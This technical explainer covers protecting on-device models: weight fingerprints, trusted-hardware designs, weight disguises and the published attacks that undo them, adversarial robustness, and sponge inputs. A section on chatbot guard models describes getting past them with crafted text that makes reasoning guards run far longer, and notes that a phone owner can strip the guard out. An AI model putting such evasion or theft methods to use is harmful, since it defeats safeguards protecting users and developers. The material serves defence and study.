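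A checksum is a short number calculated from the weights, which the device can compare with a trusted value. It has to be cryptographic, because an attacker could fool a simple sum by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount, such as 128. In *BridgeHammer*'s tests, calculating a SHA-256 checksum took 2.4 milliseconds for 262 KiB of weights and 206 milliseconds for 24.3 MiB. At that rate, a 16 GB language model would take about two minutes, although several processor cores could share the work. Bits can also flip after the check, so the device has to repeat it.

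If a microcontroller needs 50 clock cycles per byte, fingerprinting the person detector at 120 MHz takes about 0.14 seconds. That delay is easily acceptable at start-up or once an hour, but not before every picture.

Range limits cap implausibly large values between layers. If the limit is 6 and a damaged weight produces 16,384, the next layer receives 6. The check takes only a comparison or two per value and can limit the damage from many floating-point errors. It had no effect on the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, because 8-bit models already limit their values to nearly the same range.

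Redundant computation means running the model twice and comparing the answers. It catches a glitch that affects only one run, but roughly doubles the time and energy. On the ESP-EYE, each picture would take 1.3 seconds instead of 0.66. If the stored weights are damaged, both runs give the same wrong answer, so the device also needs a second copy of the model.

| Defence | Cost | Rented GPU | Phone | Cheap microcontroller |
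|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | 6.5% of memory, 3–10% slower on an A6000 | Common, but sometimes off | Usually missing for main memory | Often missing, or covers only some memory |
| Separating tenants | A larger share of a GPU | Practical | Difficult, since apps share memory | Unnecessary with one program |
| Weight fingerprint | 2.4 ms for 262 KiB on a desktop processor | Practical | Practical | Practical at intervals |
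| Range limits | A comparison or two per value | Useful for floating point | Useful for floating point | Little benefit for 8-bit models |
| Running the model twice | About twice the time and energy | Expensive | Drains the battery | Too slow for most pictures |

ECC is the hardest of these to add later because the hardware has to support it, and even some GPUs don't, according to Tom's Hardware. Better edge computers may support it. NVIDIA's 2025 advice to turn on ECC included its Jetson boards, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Cheap microcontrollers also often lack glitch detectors.

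Software can still make secure boot harder to glitch by checking the signature twice, with a random delay in between. If a glitch has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating each check, an attempt defeats both with a chance of 1 in 100 million. At one attempt per second, the attacker's average wait rises from less than three hours to about three years. The benefit could be much smaller because real faults may not be independent, but the second check lengthens only start-up, not the time needed to process each picture.

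## Running the model inside protected hardware on the device

An app that decrypts its model into ordinary memory exposes the weights to anyone who controls the phone's operating system. TrustZone, the usual trusted execution environment (TEE) on Arm phones, can prevent this if the model runs in the secure world, which has its own small operating system.

The person detector is small enough to run in the secure world. Its file is 325 KB, and *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory. The doorbell company's main obstacle is getting permission to use it. *Offline Model Guard* (2020) points out that TrustZone only weakly isolates programs inside the secure world from each other, so each extra program gives attackers another way in. Phone makers therefore decide what runs there, and a company can't add a program through an app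 store. The doorbell company has more freedom with its own doorbells, because it controls their firmware.

The company would already have to trust a large amount of code. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) counts about 192,000 lines of trusted firmware and 243,000 lines in the secure world's operating system. A serious flaw in either could expose the model.

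### Why larger models are difficult

A chatbot needs far more memory than the secure world normally has. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, takes 7.5 GB at 8 bits per weight. A server TEE can protect a virtual machine of that size and, on some hardware, its GPU. TrustZone can usually protect only about eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block.

Unbroken blocks of memory are hard to find on a device that has been running other programs, because the free memory is scattered. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay this causes on a development board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use. Allocating 8 GB as one block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. Reserving the 8 GB permanently avoids the wait but leaves less memory for everything else. In one test, it cut the speed of a database in the normal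 world by 43%.

Phones also have an NPU, an accelerator for neural networks, but manufacturers assign it to the normal world so that ordinary apps can use it. A model in the secure world must therefore run on the main processor. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B took 30.06 seconds to process a 128-token prompt this way, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world.

Switching the NPU between the normal and secure worlds is possible but awkward. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one manufacturer's NPU driver, with the parts of Linux it relies on, has more than 60,000 lines of code. Copying this code into the secure world would add many possible flaws. Restarting the driver would also take 32 milliseconds at every switch.

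### Keeping the whole model inside

*TZ-LLM* runs the entire language model in TrustZone and still uses the NPU. It works as follows:

1. The phone stores the model as an encrypted file. When a request arrives, the secure world obtains some memory from the normal operating system, blocks the normal world's access to it, and decrypts the first layers into it.
2. While those layers run, the system allocates memory for the next ones and loads them. It can plan ahead because the model always uses its layers in the same order.
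3. The full NPU driver stays in the normal world and handles scheduling and power. For each protected job, a second driver of about 1,000 lines takes control of the NPU from inside the secure world.
4. After the answer, the system frees the memory from the last layer backwards, which keeps the remaining secure memory in one block. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay loaded for the next request.

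Preparing an eight-billion-weight model could add 11.6 seconds to each request without this overlap. With the overlap, the first token arrived 5.2% to 28.3% later than in the normal world, and the following tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected model in this comparison also loaded its layers while running. An unprotected model kept fully loaded on the phone would respond sooner, so users might notice a larger difference.

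*FlexServe* avoids the need for unbroken blocks of memory by adding a small hypervisor beneath the normal operating system that can hide any individual page, usually 4 KB, from the normal world. Android can still request a page back when other apps need it, but can't read it while the model is using it. The hypervisor protects the NPU in a similar way. On average, the first token arrived about ten times sooner than with a simple TrustZone design, and 2.4 times sooner than with one that used the NPU and overlapped loading.

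Researchers disagree about whether a hypervisor is worth the slowdown it causes. It adds a step to many memory accesses, and *TZ-LLM* rejects it after measuring an average slowdown of 2.0% in ordinary apps, with a maximum of 9.8%. Wu and colleagues switch the extra step off when no protected model is active, and report that other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance while one was running. A phone whose chatbot is used a few times a day would probably slow down little under either design. The hypervisor's slowdown would be more noticeable with an assistant that always runs in the background.

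*ASGARD* protects the model in a virtual machine instead of TrustZone's secure world. It builds on pKVM, a hypervisor in recent versions of Android that can hide a virtual machine's memory from Android itself. *ASGARD* extends pKVM so that the virtual machine can take over the NPU and run the manufacturer's own driver for it. This required no changes to the chip maker's closed firmware.

MobileNetV1, an image classifier, took 2.01% longer to run under ASGARD than without protection. The person detector is a much smaller version of the same network. The overhead can be larger when a model uses operations that the NPU doesn't support, because each handover to the main processor involves Android. For one small text model, ASGARD initially added 34% to the running time. Grouping the unsupported operations reduced the handovers from 38 to 20 and the overhead to 3%.

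All three designs hide every weight from the normal world, but some information still gets out. In ASGARD, Android can detect when the NPU returns work, which reveals something about the model's structure. FlexServe can't hide a prompt that comes from an ordinary app, because an intruder in the normal world can read it before it reaches the model. The designs also don't try to defend against side channels or most physical attacks. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who can probe the wires to a separate memory chip may be able to read the weights directly.

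All three groups tested their systems on development boards with Rockchip processors from the same family. Retail phones use other NPUs and drivers, so the overheads on phones could be quite different.

### Keeping only part of the model inside

Another approach is to put only the most sensitive layers in the secure world. DarkneTZ protects the last few layers, which tend to reveal the most about whether a particular example was in the training data. Oesch and colleagues note that DarkneTZ reduces the risk from membership inference. The other layers run in the normal world, where anyone who controls the phone can copy them.

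The exposed layers don't work on their own, but they can help an attacker imitate the full model if the developer started from a public one. The attacker downloads the same public model, replaces the corresponding layers with the ones copied from the phone, collects some answers from the protected model, and trains the combination on them. The public model supplies reasonable starting values for the missing layers, so the attacker needs much less data than someone starting from scratch.

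*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) showed that attacks using a public model undermine earlier ways of dividing a network. In its own design, TEESlice, the developer chooses the division before training, then leaves a public model unchanged in the normal world and trains small additional pieces, called slices, on private data. Only the slices need to go in the TEE, because the rest of the model is already public. The training procedure looks for the smallest set of slices that keeps the model's accuracy.

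The paper reports moderate overhead and no loss of accuracy. However, TEESlice can't protect a finished model, because the developer has to build the model this way from the start. It also needs a suitable public model, so a company with a detector trained entirely on its own pictures would have no public part to leave outside the protected hardware.

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides an existing model more selectively. It scores each tensor, a block of weights within a layer, by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how much the model's errors fell when that tensor was trained. The second measures how far the private model's attention (the parts of a picture that most influence its answer) differs from the public model's. A tensor gets a low score if the attacker could obtain something similar from the public model.

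The developer then simulates a theft and protects more tensors until a stolen copy is hardly more accurate than one made without seeing any weights. *TensorShield* ran 5.85 times as fast on average as designs that protect every layer, and 25.35 times as fast in the best case. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to adapters by protecting only those that would help a thief most.

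*TensorShield* simulates a thief who queries the model with at most 1% as many pictures as the training set contains. A phone's owner faces no such limit, and with more answers might be able to reconstruct tensors that looked safe in the simulation. TensorShield also disguises some of the sensitive tensors and leaves them outside the TEE, so its security depends partly on how well they are disguised.

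### Using an accelerator that the TEE does not trust

Most of a network's computation is multiplying inputs by weights. A TEE can send the multiplications to an ordinary accelerator and do the smaller steps itself, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Slalom, an early design of this type, checks the accelerator's results and can also hide the inputs from it, but not the weights.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are 4 and 5, and the weights are (3, 2) for the first output and (1, 4) for the second. The correct outputs are

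$$4 \times 3 + 5 \times 2 = 22 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 \times 1 + 5 \times 4 = 24.$$

To hide the inputs 4 and 5 from the accelerator, the TEE adds random numbers, for example 10 and 20, and sends 14 and 25. The accelerator multiplies these by the weights and returns 92 and 114. The TEE has already calculated that the random numbers alone would give 70 and 90, so it subtracts these to get 22 and 24, the results for the real inputs. The accelerator never sees the real inputs, but it needs the actual weights to do the multiplication.

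To check the answer, the TEE secretly picks two more random numbers, such as 2 and 7, and uses them to combine the weights in advance. The first input's weights give 3 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 13, and the second's give 2 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 32. The outputs, combined in the same way, should match the inputs multiplied by 13 and 32:

$$22 \times 2 + 24 \times 7 = 212 = 4 \times 13 + 5 \times 32.$$

If the accelerator had returned 22 and 25, the left side would be 219 and the TEE would reject the result. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the check takes 1,536 multiplications instead of the 589,824 needed to repeat the calculation. The check stops an intruder from altering the detector's answers on the accelerator, but not from copying the weights.

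Hiding the weights requires a different mask. The TEE could add 5 and 1 to the first output's weights, changing (3, 2) to (8, 3). The accelerator would return 4 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 47. The TEE would then subtract the mask's contribution, 4 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 25, to get 22. Using a different random number for every weight hides the weights well. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that calculating the mask's contribution takes as many multiplications as the original layer, so using the accelerator saves the TEE no multiplications.

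Preparing the input masks has a similar problem. Each mask is a set of random numbers, and the TEE needs its product with the weights, which takes a full multiplication to compute. To avoid repeating this multiplication, some systems compute a few masks in advance and mix them to make new ones. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that an attacker who observes enough mixtures can separate the masks from the data. The attack recovered secret rearrangements of the weights in one type of system and bypassed the integrity checks in others.

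### Disguised weights and how attackers undo them

Practical designs disguise the weights in ways that the TEE can undo with little computation. If the TEE multiplies the first output's weights by 10, the accelerator receives (30, 20) and returns 220, which the TEE divides by 10 to recover 22. The TEE can also shuffle the order of the outputs and restore it afterwards. ShadowNet, a design for phones, combines scaling and shuffling with an extra mask.

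ShadowNet still slows the model considerably, because the phone has to switch between worlds and process the data each time the network moves to a different kind of layer. Moon and colleagues simulated it on MobileNetV1 and found that ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast. Even when they left out the disguise and kept only the switching, ASGARD was 1.4 times as fast. *TZ-LLM* adds that many disguises don't work with quantised models, which phones need to save memory.

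In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a weakness that these disguises share. The weights for one output can be drawn as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. That direction is usually almost the same as in the public model, because further training turns the arrows only slightly.

Suppose the public model's weight vectors were (2.9, 2.1) and (1.2, 3.9). The disguised vector (30, 20) has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the first and 0.77 with the second, where 1 means the same direction. The attacker therefore knows that it belongs to the first output. They shrink it to the length of the matching public vector and then correct the lengths with a little training.

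This attack, ArrowMatch, matched more than 98% of the arrows correctly and defeated all five disguises tested, including ShadowNet's. The stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without access to the weights. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 1.70 times, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

The same paper proposes a stronger disguise called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. The TEE chooses one secret arrow $v$ for the whole layer and adds a different multiple of it to each weight arrow $w_i$:

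$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers. It then shuffles the results. With $v = (1, -6)$, $p_1 = 2$ and $q_1 = 3$, the arrow (3, 2) becomes (9, −14), which points in a very different direction. For the inputs 4 and 5, the accelerator returns −34. The TEE calculates that $v$ alone gives −26 and recovers the answer:

$$\frac{-34 - 3 \times (-26)}{2} = 22.$$

The TEE needs the −26 only once for the whole layer, regardless of the number of outputs. In a 768-by-768 layer, the TEE does about 2,300 multiplications and divisions to remove the disguise, and the accelerator does the other 590,000. ArrowCloak reduced the original attack's success to roughly what a thief could achieve without the weights. On a computer with Intel's SGX, it was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE.

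Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) by exploiting its use of one secret arrow, $v$, per layer. Every disguised arrow contains some multiple of $v$, so the arrows vary unusually strongly along that direction. The attacker finds the direction with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition, then removes it from both the disguised and the public weights. An arrow in this layer has 768 numbers, so losing one direction leaves plenty of information for matching.

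The attack needed no queries or training data. It matched at least 99.92% of the arrows, and the recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as a well-known cryptographic problem. According to Liu and colleagues, rewriting ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem does not prove this, because a proof would have to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve the problem.

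Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but increases the computation inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). With 512 vectors, the recovered copy of a two-class text classifier agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. But removing the contributions of 512 vectors from a 768 by 768 layer takes about 786,000 multiplications, more than running the layer itself inside the TEE would take.

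Zhou, Li and colleagues published a broader attack, called Collapse, in September 2026. They showed that the main weight disguises in several systems are combinations of four operations: scaling, shuffling, changing a few weights, and adding a few shared vectors. Collapse undoes all four. Some TEEs regularly change the disguise to stop attackers from learning it, but Collapse compares the versions to find what they have in common. An attacker using Collapse got models that were about 90% accurate on average, compared with 91% when the attacker had the undisguised weights and 63% when the attacker had no weights.

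The researchers also propose a new disguise that mixes the weights of different outputs and inputs. It reduced the stolen models' average accuracy to 62% and took about as long as ArrowCloak. However, they tested it only against Collapse and did not adapt that attack to the new disguise. ArrowCloak also looked secure against the attack it was designed to stop, so this test is not yet enough reason for a company to rely on the new disguise.

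Disguises may not save enough work to be useful. In the same paper's prototype, one block of a language model took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. The GPU was calculating for only 6 of those milliseconds, and nearly all the rest was spent moving data and adding or removing the disguise. The TEE's part was written in Python, so a careful implementation should be much faster. But *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also describes existing designs as either slow or insecure.

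### Phones already on sale, new chips and microcontrollers

None of these designs is something an app developer can simply add to an app. They differ in how much help the developer needs from the phone maker:

| Design | What stays secret | What the phone's owner can still read or observe | Measured speed | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | All weights | Answers and timing | First token 5.2–28.3% later, other tokens 1.3–4.9% slower | Operating systems in both worlds |
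| FlexServe | All weights | Answers, and prompts from ordinary apps | First token 10 times sooner than with simple TrustZone | Hypervisor and both operating systems |
| ASGARD | All weights | Answers, and when the NPU hands work back | 2% slower for MobileNetV1 | Hypervisor |
| DarkneTZ | The last layers | All other weights | Protected layers have no accelerator | A program in the secure world |
| TEESlice | The private slices | The public model | Moderate overhead | The model's training, and a program in the TEE |
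| TensorShield | The most sensitive weights | Other weights, and some disguised ones | 5.85 times as fast as protecting every layer | A program in the secure world |
| ShadowNet | Little, after ArrowMatch | Disguised weights | 4.3 times slower than ASGARD in a simulation | A program in the secure world |

DarkneTZ and ShadowNet need the fewest changes to phones already on sale, but they protect the least. TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD work on existing types of chip, so a phone maker could in principle add them in a system update. ASGARD is probably the easiest of the three to adopt, because it doesn't change the closed firmware. However, it needs an NPU whose memory access the hypervisor can control, and a reliable way to reset the NPU between users.

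Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a longer-term option that brings protected virtual machines like those on servers to Arm chips. It protects memory page by page, so it avoids TrustZone's shortage of regions. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) explores this approach. CCA needs new hardware, so it can't help older phones, and Moon and colleagues reported in early 2025 that no chips supporting it were available.

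Some newer microcontrollers have a smaller version of TrustZone, often called TrustZone-M. It divides memory, storage and peripherals such as the camera into a secure side and a normal side, and lets normal code call the secure side only at approved entry points. The doorbell company could keep the whole detector and its key on the secure side and leave the network software on the normal side.

This should slow the detector very little, since the same processor runs both halves. The main drawback is that the company has to set aside enough memory for the model and its working data, and the network software can't use that memory. The company also has to decide which half controls the camera. If the normal half does, an intruder can replace the picture before it reaches the detector. Moving the camera to the secure half prevents that but adds camera software to the code that has to be free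 of flaws.

The benchmark's reference board has an older Arm processor without TrustZone-M. Disguising the weights would be pointless because the board has no separate accelerator to send them to. The company can still lock the debugging connection, block outside access to the chip's storage and use secure boot. Many such chips also have a memory protection unit, which can stop the network software from reading the part of storage that holds the model. But any code that runs with full privileges can turn this unit off, so one serious flaw in the firmware may expose the weights.

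## Resisting misleading and power-draining inputs with little compute

Protected hardware can hide the person detector's weights, but the detector still processes whatever the camera captures. An attacker can therefore try to mislead it by holding a doctored poster in front of the doorbell, without access to the chip. Some defences against such inputs need extra compute only once, on the training cluster, while others need it for every picture.

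### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the model's error low even after an attacker has made the worst small change to each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the change, and $L$ measures how wrong the answer is. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each pixel separately. Researchers often set it to 8 brightness steps out of 255, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

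The training program approximates the worst change by attacking its own model. It calculates how each pixel affects the error, moves every pixel two steps in the harmful direction, and undoes any change beyond the limit. It usually repeats this ten times, then trains on the result with the correct label. Each round of the attack takes one pass forward and back through the network, as does the training step, so $k$ rounds require about $k + 1$ passes where ordinary training makes one.

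For ten steps, that suggests 11 times the work, none of it done on the device. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at about nine for a common version of the method. An attack step takes a little less compute than a training step because it needs gradients only for the picture, not the weights.

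*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, CIFAR-100 has 100, and ImageNet has 1,000 in larger photographs.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Most robust model, ordinary pictures | Same model, under attack | Average accuracy lost on ordinary pictures, all models |
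|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column includes only models for which Bunzel could find an ordinary model with exactly the same structure. The newest robust model in the comparison is from 2024.

Losing eight points would lower the person detector's accuracy from 86% to 78%. The benchmark requires 80%, according to *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022). A doorbell that classifies one picture a second would make about 6,900 more mistakes a day, even without an attacker.

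Extra training can partly make up for a smaller model. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that correctly classified 71.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack. It beat an earlier network with 267 million weights that had used the same amount of computing. They also estimated that a model half the most efficient size could perform as well with about 10% more computing in training. The extra training would be worthwhile for a company that trains a model once and ships a hundred thousand copies. However, the 79 million weights take up 79 MB at 8 bits each, about 40 times the reference microcontroller's storage. The estimate also may not apply to the person detector, which has about 300,000 weights, because the smallest network behind the estimate had six million.

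Larger models won't solve the problem either. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much compute a developer uses. The three people in their study would also have scored about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like the original object.

Adversarial training works best against the kind of change used in training. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than eight steps. The doorbell company would also have to train on pictures with adversarial stickers, because a stranger can easily tape one to a jacket and use it on every doorbell in the fleet.

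### Training a large model and shipping a small one

Small networks usually gain less from adversarial training than large ones, because they have fewer weights to fit both ordinary and altered pictures. In robust distillation, the company first trains a large robust network, the teacher, on the cluster. It then trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's scores on altered pictures, and the device runs only the student. The scores contain more information than a label. If the teacher gives a picture 70% for "cat" and 25% for "dog", the student also learns that "dog" is the closest wrong answer.

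Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DARD* that compact students can inherit robustness from large teachers, but other results suggest that they lose much of it. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. Two older methods produced students that were 41% to 44% accurate under AutoAttack, and the paper's own method reached about 50%. The best large model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75%. ResNet-18 has more than 30 times as many weights as the person detector, so the detector would probably keep even less of a teacher's robustness.

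The teachers in that experiment were very robust but passed on little of their robustness through existing methods, so a company can't choose a teacher by the teacher's own score alone. The teacher may also be wrong about a picture that the program altered to fool the student. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) addresses this by making two versions of each picture, one that misleads the student and one that helps the teacher answer correctly. This method had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the student methods compared in the paper.

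### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training and distillation don't prove that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing, which takes the majority answer over many noisy copies of a picture, does offer a guarantee, but most of its cost falls on inference. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives the leading answer to a noisy copy with a probability of at least $p_A$ and any other answer with a probability of at most $p_B$. Then no change shorter than

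$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter which answer is most likely. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p_A$ is 0.99, the certified radius $R$ is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over the detector's 9,216 pixels, alters each pixel by about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each pixel by 0.5 makes a change of length 10, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

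The program needs many copies because it has to estimate $p_A$ from their votes. If all 100 copies agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.375. If 100,000 copies agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with the same confidence, and the radius is about 0.95. Doing 1,000 times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by a factor of about 2.5.

If a model takes 10 milliseconds per picture, a device that runs the noisy copies one by one needs 1 second for 100 copies and about 17 minutes for 100,000. The ESP-EYE, which takes 0.66 seconds per picture, would need 66 seconds and 18 hours. The company can't do the voting in advance on the cluster, because each guarantee applies to only one picture. The model also has to train on noisy pictures, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

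A GPU can process many copies together because one small picture leaves most of its circuits idle. Suppose a GPU takes 10 milliseconds to process one picture and 50 to process a batch of 1,000. It would then process 100,000 copies in 5 seconds. Batching greatly shortens the wait, but the GPU still does the arithmetic for every copy. At 100,000 copies per picture, a doorbell that sent one picture a second would need five GPUs. At 100 copies per picture, one GPU could serve 200 doorbells, compared with 20,000 without smoothing.

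### Ensembles, filters and detectors

An ensemble combines the answers of several different models. Five versions of the person detector would take up 1.6 MB of the reference board's 2 MB of storage and take five times as long to run as one. A cloud GPU can run them at the same time. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Garrison that divides GPUs into partitions and made ensemble inference 6.6 times as fast. An ensemble often adds less protection than the number of models suggests, because models that learn from the same pictures tend to share weaknesses, and an attacker can design a picture to fool all of them.

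Input purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the model processes the picture. Simple filters such as JPEG compression take little time on a phone. Stronger purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many steps. If the diffusion model needed 50 steps of 100 milliseconds each, purifying each picture would take five seconds.

Filters often look effective until an attacker takes them into account. Gu and colleagues tested 12 simple preprocessing defences, including JPEG compression, blurring and random resizing, on an app that sends a picture to the cloud only when the device is uncertain about it. The attacker altered pictures to make the device uncertain. After the attacker adapted to each defence, the device still sent at least 99.8% of the altered pictures to the cloud. An attacker can adapt by calculating gradients as if the filter left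 the picture unchanged, and averaging them over any random choices the filter makes.

A detector tries to recognise a doctored picture and reject it. Feature squeezing, for example, compares the model's output on the original picture with its outputs on simplified copies, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. With two copies, this takes three inferences instead of one. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would reject 864 unaltered pictures a day from a doorbell camera that takes one a second. For microcontrollers, Huckelberry and colleagues prefer defences built into training, because preprocessing may need too much power, memory and computing.

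The table compares these defences for the 10-millisecond model and the GPU in the smoothing example. It leaves out the time for filtering or adding noise.

| Defence | Inferences per picture | Device, one at a time | Cloud GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training or robust distillation | 1 | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Feature squeezing with two copies | 3 | 30 ms | Little more than 10 ms |
| Ensemble of five models | 5 | 50 ms | 10–50 ms |
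| Smoothing with 100 copies | 100 | 1 s | At most 50 ms |
| Smoothing with 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 17 minutes | 5 s |

### Guard models for chatbots

People can also mislead a chatbot, for example with a prompt that gets it to give dangerous instructions. Many services add a guard model, a separate language model that checks each prompt and answer and can block it. In the cloud, the guard can have billions of weights and its own GPU, and the company can update it as soon as someone finds a way past it. On a phone, the guard has to share memory and battery with the chatbot.

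Meta released Llama Guard 3 as a model with eight billion weights and as a compressed 440 MB version for phones. On an ordinary Android phone's main processor, the compressed version took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, on top of the chatbot's own delay. In Meta's 2024 tests on English text, it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless examples, compared with 4.0% for the large model.

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they decide, and attackers can make them write far more than they need to. Gu and colleagues report that crafted text made guards produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens and take up to 148 times as long. In the cloud, a single poisoned document could delay other AI agents that shared the guard. On a phone, only the owner has to wait, but if the guard normally writes 50 tokens at ten tokens a second, a 63-fold increase turns five seconds into more than five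 minutes. A guard that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't have this weakness.

A guard on a phone can protect the owner from other people's text, such as instructions hidden in a web page. It can't stop the owner from misusing the chatbot, because the owner can remove the guard from the app.

### Quantised and pruned models

Rounding can hide a small change or enlarge it. If a layer rounds its results to multiples of 0.5, a change from 0.10 to 0.20 disappears, but a change from 0.24 to 0.26 turns 0 into 0.5. Experiments have given mixed results on which effect matters more. Huckelberry and colleagues describe work by Costa and Pinto in which 8-bit models resisted four attacks better than 16-bit and full-precision versions. In another study, models with one to four bits per weight did about as well as 32-bit ones. However, researchers at MIT reported in 2019 that ordinary quantised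 models were easier to fool, because small changes grew from layer to layer.

Part of the disagreement may come from the type of attack. Costa and Pinto used four black-box attacks. One of them, ZOO, changes a pixel slightly and measures how the model's score changes. If the score comes in steps of 1/256, a change that should raise it by 0.001 will usually leave it the same, so the attacker learns nothing. White-box attackers have a similar problem if they calculate gradients through the rounding, because the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere.

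Researchers call this gradient masking. The model looks robust because the attack can't find a harmful change, although one may exist. An attacker who has the 8-bit file can get around this by calculating gradients on a floating-point copy and trying the resulting picture on the 8-bit model. Huckelberry and colleagues also cite a study in which quantised networks withstood 98% to 99.7% of the adversarial examples that researchers had given the full-precision versions. That result is weak evidence of how well the networks would withstand pictures prepared for the quantised model itself.

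The company can check for masked gradients by running both white-box and black-box attacks. If the black-box attack succeeds more often despite using less information, the white-box attack is probably not working. The company can also remove the limit on how far each pixel may change. The model's accuracy should then fall to almost zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If accuracy stays high, the attack is faulty.

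The evidence on pruning is also mixed. Ordinary pruning may delete small weights that matter mainly when an attacker has altered the image. HYDRA, a method from 2020, instead uses the adversarial training objective to choose which weights to delete, and preserves more of the model's robustness.

Compression alone is not a sufficient defence. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attack on a tiny device that classified sensor readings succeeded 96% of the time at its highest strength. Combining compression with adversarial training looks more promising. Costa and Pinto found that defences that worked at full precision also worked after quantisation, and two forms of adversarial training gave the best results. The company already has to test the final 8-bit file for backdoors, so it can run these attacks on it too.

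### Inputs that make a model work harder

An attacker may want to drain a battery or delay an answer without making the model wrong. Researchers call an input that does this a sponge example. How much it can achieve depends on whether the amount of work varies from one input to another. Gu and colleagues collected these measurements:

| Target | What the attacker increases | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
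| Image classifiers, in a later study | Values that are not zero | At most about 3% more energy |
| Language models | Mostly the number of tokens | About 30 times the energy and time |
| Translation on a phone | The length of the translation | More than 30 times the battery use |
| Models that reason before answering | The length of the reasoning | 6–7 times the tokens, 18,759 on average |
| Object tracker on an NVIDIA Jetson board | False objects to follow | Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 ms |

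An ordinary image classifier does the same multiplications for every picture, but some accelerators save energy by skipping those that involve a zero. Many of the values inside the classifier are zero because each layer replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a layer has 1,000 values and 600 of them are zero. An accelerator that skips zeros processes the other 400. If a sponge example reduces the number of zeros to 400, the accelerator processes 600 values, or 50% more. A chip that multiplies every value does no extra work.

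Language models are easier to exploit because their own output determines when they stop writing. In one set of attacks on translation systems, changing a single character could make a model continue until it reached its maximum length. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs.

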